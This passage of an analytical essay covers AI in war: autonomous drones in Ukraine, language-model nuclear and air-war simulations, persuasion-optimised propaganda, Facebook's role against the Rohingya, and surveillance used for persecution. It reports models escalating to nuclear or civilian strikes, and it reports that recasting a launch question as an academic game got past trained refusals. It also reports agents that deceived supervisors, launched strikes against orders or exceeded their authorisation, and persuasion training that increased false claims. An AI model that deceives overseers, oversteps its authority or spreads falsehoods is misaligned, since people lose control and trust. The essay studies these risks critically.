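Coordinated weapons predate the current interest in AI. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago, and in a salvo the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. The Straits Times credits Israel with the first drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, but it is unclear how those drones communicated. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the current use of "swarm" even for Russia's large attacks with Shahed drones. To count as a swarm, the drones must also adjust to one another.

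Most of the systems that companies have described in Ukraine leave the choice of target to people. Drones using the Pasika system fly to an area, communicate by radio and circle until they receive an order to strike targets the operator has identified. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Alex Fink, the head of Swarmer, said forces had used his company's technology in combat since April 2024, with people either flying the attack or selecting its target. The Straits Times dates Swarmer's first reported success to September 2025, when a single operator controlled one scout and two bombers. Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25 drones. In May 2026 the director of Ukraine's Defense AI Center said drone swarms were still "in the test phase", and the head of a rival drone company called them "completely overrated".

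The "last mile" autonomy mentioned earlier is more common, and the operator still picks the target, as the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN explained in August 2026, citing Business Insider. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a CSIS finding that such guidance raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can replace eight or nine. But nobody can call off the attack if a civilian appears after the link fails.

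Sources disagree about whether any weapon in the war in Ukraine selects its targets entirely by itself. CSIS found no system there that independently finds, selects and engages targets, but it interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who may know less about Russian weapons than about their own. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, considers Russia's V2U to be such a system. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found a computer running AI software, and versions from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. The lack of that equipment is good evidence that nobody could control those versions in flight, but it doesn't show how narrowly people had defined the target before launch.

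Asharq Al-Awsat, summarising a June 2026 New Scientist report, describes a single test two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones searched an area and attacked whatever they found. Alexander Kokhanovsky, who oversaw their manufacture, said they had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew other drones over the area, found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and inferred that the test drones had hit them. This is the strongest public claim that AI alone has killed people in battle, but it rests on one manufacturer's account. Defence companies say Ukraine currently bars AI from the final stage of an attack, while Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that a drone used in Crimea could select targets without a pilot.

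In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. McAuliffe reports that people chose the general area and software selected the exact point to strike. If so, the people who launched the drone chose to let software pick a target in an area where civilians were buying fuel.

There is no reliable count of attacks in which software selected the target. McAuliffe cites reports that drones with AI guidance make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's production, and most of them probably attacked targets that people had chosen. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

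The best-established US examples of autonomous weapons are defensive. Phalanx guns have protected warships since the 1970s by identifying and shooting at incoming missiles using criteria set by people. The Pentagon now plans to have a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Asharq Al-Awsat also mentions claims that the US is developing two types of drone, Goalkeeper and the naval Whiplash, that could choose and destroy their own targets. Even if true, these claims do not show that the US has used such a weapon in combat.

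Published research reveals more about China's work in this area than any public account of its weapons in service. Liu and colleagues, scientists at a state academy, are studying how aircraft can divide up a fight. Their policy won 87% of its fights in a simulator, but that result doesn't show whether any Chinese aircraft carries the policy or whether a pilot would have to approve its shots.

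## Language models that plan and advise in war

An officer can give a general language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, a new objective by typing it, whereas developers have to retrain air-combat software to change its objective. The US military already uses such models inside Maven and is testing others for planning. One project, Thunderforge, went to a team including Scale AI in March 2025. According to Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, its planned functions include drafting operations plans and orders and testing courses of action in automated wargames.

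### Goals and limits in prose

A language model's objective has several layers. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Most then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The user then adds a written instruction, often called a system prompt, that gives the model a role, a mission and some limits. It might read: "You advise the commander of a coastal brigade. Keep the port open until Friday. Do not recommend attacks on hospitals." Suppliers' usage policies add further written limits.

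The instruction adds text to the model's input without changing the model itself. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given all the text before it, and builds its answer from those probabilities. In the general rule given earlier, a hard constraint removes actions from *C*, the permitted set. A sentence in the prompt is part of *s*, the input, so it can make an answer less likely but cannot rule it out.

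Suppose a model would recommend striking a hospital in 5% of its answers, and the sentence about hospitals cuts this to 0.5%. If the brigade asks for three recommendations a day for two weeks, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation falls from 88% to 19%. A separate program that deletes every recommendation to strike a listed hospital would reduce that chance to zero for those hospitals.

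A program can enforce only limits it can check, and nobody can list everything that counts as "excessive harm" or "a measured response". Limits written in prose for a language model also cover cases that nobody foresaw. For example, a model may detect from a report that a school gym now serves as a clinic, which a filter with an old list would miss. However, the user has to accept the model's interpretation of those limits.

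A commander who asks a language model for a limited response, or remarks that time is short, may not expect the way the model interprets those words. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". In another, Anthropic's Claude cited "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'" as a reason it had to press its advantage.

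### The escalation wargames

In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight invented nations, with actions ranging from trade talks and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All the models tested escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), although peaceful actions remained more common than escalation. Nuclear attacks were rare, but escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern.

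Apart from GPT-4, the models did little to de-escalate even in scenarios that began without a crisis. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the training text may be partly responsible, because scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they calm a crisis.

Payne gave newer models a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model met each rival six times and played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The goal and deadline depended on the scenario:

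| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing told the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies will reconsider their ties if you back down |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | A rising power challenges a declining one, which must not appear weak |
| Resources | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins everything |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Failing to resolve the crisis will be a major strategic defeat |
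| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of your government and independence |
| First strike | 15 turns | The enemy is about to launch, and whoever hesitates faces annihilation |

Games without a deadline could last up to 40 turns. Payne ranked the actions on a scale that the models could not see. All-out conventional war scored 100, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000.

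| Model | Wins against rivals, no deadline | Wins against rivals, deadline | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more | Games reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 17% of the time and lost to every rival. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game. Both of its all-out nuclear attacks were accidents, because the simulation randomly raised some nuclear-level actions by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and the "strictly limited" campaign in the other. Gemini's single all-out attack was deliberate.

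Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That figure may be too high, because he counts every action that scores 450 or more, including threats that score 850 and 950. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is the scoring. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game, so a concession would usually have lost a model territory at once. But the scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules in the games without a deadline, and lost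 them.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different briefings. The first-strike briefing says that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and the one on regime survival says that "all options must be considered". All three all-out nuclear attacks, deliberate or accidental, occurred in these two scenarios. A model that launches after reading such a briefing may be following it closely.

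### What changed when the instructions changed

Two experiments from August 2026, neither an exact repeat of Payne's game, help separate the model's tendencies from the wording of its task. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) reduced the crisis to one decision in the last round of a game. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Launching guarantees victory. The prompt includes the line "Your leadership expects you to WIN" and does not mention civilians or ethics.

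Touchent tested whether each of nine models would launch a nuclear strike, with 30 runs in each of three situations. When the country was losing, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs. When the country was comfortably ahead and would win anyway, GPT-5.2 still launched every time, while Opus never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of runs when losing, 93% when level and 40% when ahead. Several models refuse to answer when a user asks directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Changing the setting was enough to bypass a limit that training had apparently put in place.

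Changing the language also had a large effect. In the situation where the country was already winning, Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to write all its analysis in English. When he kept the English prompt but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. When both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese, it was 7%. He suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims, but he could not inspect the training data. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. An instruction unrelated to nuclear weapons can therefore change a model's launch decisions more than a rule about them would, at least if the model is close to undecided.

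In the second experiment, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice without telling them to win. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and also most often recommended no escalation at all.

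GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's game and DeepSeek V3.2 in 83% to 100% of its English runs, but each recommended nuclear use in no more than 1.9% of its answers to the escalation scenarios. The scenarios differ in many ways besides the order to win, including whether the enemy can retaliate, so the gap does not measure the effect of that order. It does show that a model's launch rate in one game does little to predict its behavior in another.

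Jensen and colleagues also tested changes to the scenario one at a time. When they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the situation was otherwise identical. Some of that difference could be sensible advice to a weaker state, but it could also come from a stereotype in the training text, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

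Instructions can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used a 14-day wargame with 27 possible actions to test two simple measures that an ordinary user could apply. The measures gave promising first results, but only on one small model that its developers had not trained for safety, so the results are weak evidence about the larger models that a military would probably use.

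### Strikes on civilian objects

Most military planning is about conventional attacks, where a model might choose strikes that break the law of war. Drinkall tested for this in 90 simulated air wars, 30 each for GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries for 14 days, starting with a surprise attack by one country on another. He set equal numbers of wars in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Besides sending messages, each country could take up to three actions a day from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

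Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. To measure tolerated harm, he gave each type of target a casualty value, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, and averaged it over the strikes the model chose:

| Model | Wars with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per war | Dual-use strikes per war | Average casualty value, days 1–4 | Average casualty value, days 10–14 |
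|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA was significantly more likely than either of the others to attack a civilian target at least once. The differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance, and the region made little difference to attacks on civilian targets. All three models became more destructive as the war went on. At least one country attacked a civilian target on 2.5% of the first four days and on 25% of the last five. A test with one question per model would miss this change.

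Six countries with three actions a day have 252 chances to act in a war. LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes are therefore at most about 1.4% of the possible choices, and Gemini's 0.90 are about 0.4%. A staff officer who reads every recommendation might catch them all, but may be less alert after approving 200 reasonable ones.

The casualty values are cruder than the counts. Drinkall based each one on the three deadliest attacks he found for that type of target, so they probably overstate the deaths from a typical strike. He also gives refugee camps a value of 86 in one place and 64 in another. The average can fall even when more people would die. A model that bombs one residential area scores 221, but if it also bombs 20 bridges, its average falls to about 15. Training a model to lower this average could therefore reward additional strikes.

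In the printed prompt, Drinkall tells each model to treat its decisions as though they affected real lives but does not mention the law of war. The benchmark therefore measures the models' default behaviour, not how often they would break an explicit ban. Drinkall also acknowledges that the list of actions, half of which are strikes, may have encouraged aggression. Removing the five civilian targets from the list would have reduced strikes on civilian targets to zero for every model. It would not have prevented dual-use strikes that cause excessive harm, because judging whether harm is excessive requires more than a list of permitted actions.

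### From a simulated leader to a real headquarters

None of these experiments tested a model in a working headquarters. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models are much more likely to influence such decisions by summarising reports and drafting options than by deciding to launch.

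Orders to win probably make the models play more aggressively than a neutral request for advice would. Real commanders also give their staff a goal and a date, as they did before the attack on Iran, so such orders don't make the games unrealistic. But commanders normally add legal limits and rules of engagement, which the nuclear games mostly left out. A more informative experiment would repeat Payne's scenarios with such limits added to the briefing, both with and without the same deadline.

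The lack of human staff probably matters more. In Payne's and Drinkall's simulations, the model's choices took effect immediately, whereas a headquarters would compare several courses of action and refer the risky ones to senior commanders. Staff can also repeat a question to check the answer. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who sees one confident recommendation has no way of knowing that the next run might contradict it. Repeating the question is not a safeguard if he keeps asking until he gets the answer he wants.

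Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and old results may not apply to them. Models can differ sharply even within one generation from the same company. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time. Escalation appeared in both the 2024 experiment and the 2026 ones, so a newer release does not by itself prevent it. A military would have to test the exact version it uses, with its own instructions, and retest it after an update.

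Human players escalate too. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human consequences from players. The design of the games could therefore explain some of the models' escalation. Existing comparisons still suggest a difference between models and people. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which people acted more cautiously in similar games, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. Payne and Drinkall had no human players in their own games, so their results don't show how many people would have made the same choices under the same scoring.

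Together, the experiments give good evidence that wording, deadlines and the choice of model can change military advice a great deal, but they don't give a usable estimate of how often a model in a real headquarters would recommend an unlawful or reckless attack.

### When a model can act

The risk grows when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps itself with software tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models deceived their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes against orders, and in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. In 2026, leading laboratories' own agents went beyond what they were authorised to do. A military agent that did the same with access to real networks or weapons could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

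The effect of an instruction such as "stay inside the exercise network" depends on how the agent interprets it, as with "strictly limited" in Payne's game. If the agent also holds passwords for live systems, that instruction may be the only safeguard against a real attack during a drill. Engineers can make a misreading less likely to cause harm by withholding the passwords and keeping the two networks separate. The software around the model then enforces the limit on its delegated authority *A*, which the prompt only describes.

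## Propaganda systems optimised to persuade

The language models that draft war plans can also write propaganda. Developers can quickly get feedback on it by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation, or by counting clicks and shares, and then train the model on the results. None of these methods measures whether the message was true.

### How persuasion becomes a score

Attitude change is the most direct measure of persuasion. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to the model, then rate their agreement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and the difference is the persuasive effect in points. Platforms rarely have such ratings, so they count clicks, comments and shares. These are weaker measures because people also share posts to mock them.

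Developers can then train the model on the messages that scored best. They can instead leave the model unchanged, have it write several messages, and send only the one that a second program predicts will score highest.

A system that scores messages on persuasiveness alone favours false ones only if they persuade better than true ones. Suppose a model writes 12 messages, 4 of them false, and the system sends the most persuasive. If true and false messages are equally persuasive, the system will send a false one a third of the time. If false messages are even slightly more persuasive, it will send them more often, and a model trained on the messages sent will write more of them.

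Requiring truth may make the chosen message only slightly less persuasive. If the persuasive effects are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, the best of 12 messages averages 9.2 points and the best of the 8 true ones averages 8.9. Recognising the false messages is the hard part. If a checker catches only one in five, developers who rely on penalising detected lies must set the penalty above 5 points to outweigh a 1-point advantage from lying. A government that wants to deceive people has no reason to require truth or penalise lies.

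### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of such training on two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. For each training item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who each gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check their messages against the source material.

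The results for text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
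| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows. The best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This was Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation in sales pitches amounts to about three more pitches, which could be chance. The paper's summary pairs that 14% with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but the gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

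Competition for an audience does not always make a model's posts more deceptive. Llama's social media posts became less deceptive, and it is unclear why. The paper's count also treats small and large falsehoods alike. One post it gives as an example of disinformation put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

A simulated customer cannot look up a product elsewhere or feel cheated when it arrives, so the simulation leaves out some of the usual penalties for lying. El and Zou ran one check with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. This supports the simulation for sales, but they did not run the same check for election statements or social media posts.

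### More claims, fewer of them true

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion in conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift the person's opinion most.

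With open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smallest model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a government or a private group could use the method without access from a large AI company. Training the Llama models on the most persuasive earlier conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not make them more persuasive.

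An ordinary instruction to supply facts and evidence also made models more persuasive. Models given this instruction shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. GPT-4o's March 2025 version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the instruction and fewer than 10 without it. But only 62% of its claims were accurate with the instruction, compared with 78% under a different one.

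Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that lies do not persuade better than facts. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making more claims, perhaps because a model runs out of well-supported ones. The test was mild, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

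Optimising an AI to persuade can greatly increase the number of inaccurate claims it makes. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points. In those conversations the AI made 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

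### AI against expert persuaders

The next experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Some of the best human persuaders received bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

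The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 to 14 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for canvassers, 7.2 for tournament winners and 8.3 for debaters. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

Speed and length seem to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to the debaters' pace and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's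 claims that were inaccurate, so developers cannot count on the audience to penalise a model for false claims.

Both studies have links to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose policy bars the researchers from sharing most of the 2026 transcripts. One reason is that conversations labelled with their effect on opinion are the training data someone would need to build a more persuasive model.

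The effects faded. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers increased it by about 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

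Getting people into such conversations is also hard. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes. If 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 did the same, the shift in the city's average opinion would be about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. A small shift can still decide a close election, and repeated conversations might add up to a larger one, though nobody has tested this yet.

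### What governments and their contractors have done

State campaigns mostly post short comments and articles. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the laboratory figures are a poor guide to what such campaigns achieve.

The most detailed inside view of a contractor comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda* reports that an institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Researchers at Vanderbilt University discovered the documents in August 2025, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security released nearly 400 pages the following month. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GoLaxy claims to have worked for Chinese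 intelligence and military bodies. A New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", which the company says can target individual internet users and reshape public opinion for the Chinese government.

DiMolfetta's *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* reports that GoLaxy compiled profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The Vanderbilt researchers also say GoLaxy ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. But a company selling propaganda has an incentive to exaggerate what it can do. The profiles also may not make its arguments much more convincing, since tailoring a message to the listener added only 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments. They may be more useful for deciding whom to approach or intimidate, and police can use similar profiles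 to choose whom to detain.

AI developers can see what the people running these campaigns ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff using thousands of fake accounts to silence critics at home and abroad. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the unit launched it without ChatGPT. A company's limits apply only to its own models, and the unit also ran Chinese models on its own computers.

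Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described people, probably working for a Chinese company with provincial government clients, who posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising electricity bills. One of their planning documents recommended repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, which is also a way to optimise for persuasion but doesn't require training a model. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts. OpenAI also described a separate campaign, probably from China too, against US tariffs and technology policy, and put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads. Accounts linked to the tariff campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. This gave OpenAI a reason to exaggerate the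 threat, which makes its low rating more credible.

A propaganda campaign's reach is easy to fake. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts and links to a company in Istanbul. Its users could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and someone requested a million for the Malaysian prime minister's account. A client who judges the platform by views could get a million without any Malaysians reading the posts, which would be a commercial version of specification gaming. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into genuine communities, or that the platform's makers won the contract they sought with Malaysia's communications regulator.

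Anthropic reported that people used four Claude accounts to write articles and broadcast scripts that appeared on outlets including Sputnik and RIA Novosti, Russian state media that already have audiences. The items Anthropic could match ranged in reach from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a script that was broadcast. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and thought the main reason was probably the popularity of the posting account. AI seems to have saved these campaigns staff and time, but they still needed a way to reach an audience.

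Democracies want similar tools. The Intercept reported in August 2025 that US Special Operations Command was seeking AI that could influence foreign audiences and suppress dissenting arguments. A procurement request does not show that the command bought or used such a system. The harm also depends on a campaign's purpose. More persuasive messages telling enemy soldiers how to surrender safely could save more lives, provided the instructions are true.

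Developers' threat reports give the numbers of accounts, posts and views, but these do not show whether a campaign changed anyone's beliefs. To measure that, researchers would have to survey people who saw the campaign and similar people who did not, before and after it ran.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

A system can also spread propaganda when its owner only wants people to keep using the product. Social media platforms predict how each user will respond to a post and show the posts with the highest scores first. In a simple version,

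score = (weight for a reaction × chance of a reaction) + (weight for a share × chance of a share)

Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a reaction and 5 for a share. A sober news report with a 2% chance of a reaction and a 0.5% chance of a share scores 0.045. A rumour that a minority is planning an attack, with a 6% chance of a reaction and a 3% chance of a share, scores 0.21, so the platform shows it first even if nobody prefers it. People who post also learn what spreads and write more of it.

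In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. They killed, tortured and raped thousands of people and drove hundreds of thousands into Bangladesh. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), a UN investigation called Facebook's role in the violence "significant". Amnesty concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted content inciting hatred and violence against the Rohingya in the months and years before the campaign. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar's Rohingya* (2022) reported that Amnesty linked this to the company's use of algorithms to increase engagement and advertising revenue.

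Facebook, now Meta, said in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence offline. Amnesty International regards this as only a partial acknowledgement and criticises the company for failing to provide an effective remedy to the Rohingya.

It is harder to establish how much of the violence the ranking system caused. One would need to know how much more hatred people saw than they would have in a feed sorted by date, whether the extra exposure changed what they believed or did, and whether there would have been less violence without it. Amnesty International notes that the UN investigators asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real-world violence. Discrimination against the Rohingya was much older than Facebook, and soldiers acting on orders did not need Facebook posts to prompt them to attack.

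In its press release, *Myanmar* (2022), Amnesty International says that Meta's algorithms and pursuit of profit "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. On the report's page, the organisation says that they substantially increased the risk of mass violence. The second claim is easier to defend, because promoting incitement can make an attack more likely, or increase public support for it, even if nobody can trace a particular killing to a particular post.

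Unlike the security forces, whose goal was wrongful, Facebook had a commercial goal. Its first fault was using engagement as a proxy, which counted an angry share as a success. Predicting engagement more accurately would have made the problem worse. But Amnesty also argues that Meta knew or should have known what its algorithms were spreading in Myanmar and failed to act. If so, the company was in much the same position as the officer who keeps using a targeting tool after learning that it selects farmers.

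## Surveillance systems that pick people out for persecution

Police can use software to choose whom to persecute, whereas Facebook's ranking system spread hatred of the Rohingya but soldiers chose whom to attack. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, a data platform flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious" in one week of June 2017, and officials sent most of them to camps.

### Persecution in international criminal law

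The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, defines persecution as intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of their group's identity. According to the text reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Persecution*, the group may be political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural or religious, or defined by gender or by other grounds that international law universally forbids. The deprivation must be connected to another crime in the statute, such as imprisonment or torture. It must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that the perpetrator knows about. Gavira Díaz and Petrossian (2025) explain in *Same Genus, Different Intent* that genocide, unlike persecution, requires a specific intent to destroy the group.

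A system's rules can be evidence of whom officials were looking for, and the responses it offers can be evidence of what they meant to do to those people, but neither proves intent. A badly built counter-terrorism tool may flag mostly members of one minority even though nobody wanted that. Officials who do intend persecution can hide it by flagging everyone who regularly leaves work at noon on Fridays, which targets Muslims without mentioning religion.

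### When a more accurate system does more harm

Suppose police in a town of 10,000 adults want to arrest the 500 who attend banned prayer meetings. Their first tool flags 60% of the worshippers and 2% of everyone else, so they arrest 300 worshippers and 190 other people. An upgrade flags 95% of the worshippers and 0.4% of everyone else, so they arrest 475 worshippers and 38 other people. Precision rises from 61% to 93%, but because the police have no right to arrest anyone for praying, the number of wrongful arrests also rises, from 490 to 513.

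A more accurate tool doesn't always lead to more arrests. If the first tool had flagged 5% of the non-worshippers, the police would have arrested 775 people, and the upgrade would have spared 262 of them, all non-worshippers. Better data, bias tests and higher precision don't protect the people the police are trying to find.

Errors can even help a persecutor. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the apparent randomness of investigations in Xinjiang adds to the fear, because people cannot tell when they are safe.

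### How the cost of a miss sets the threshold

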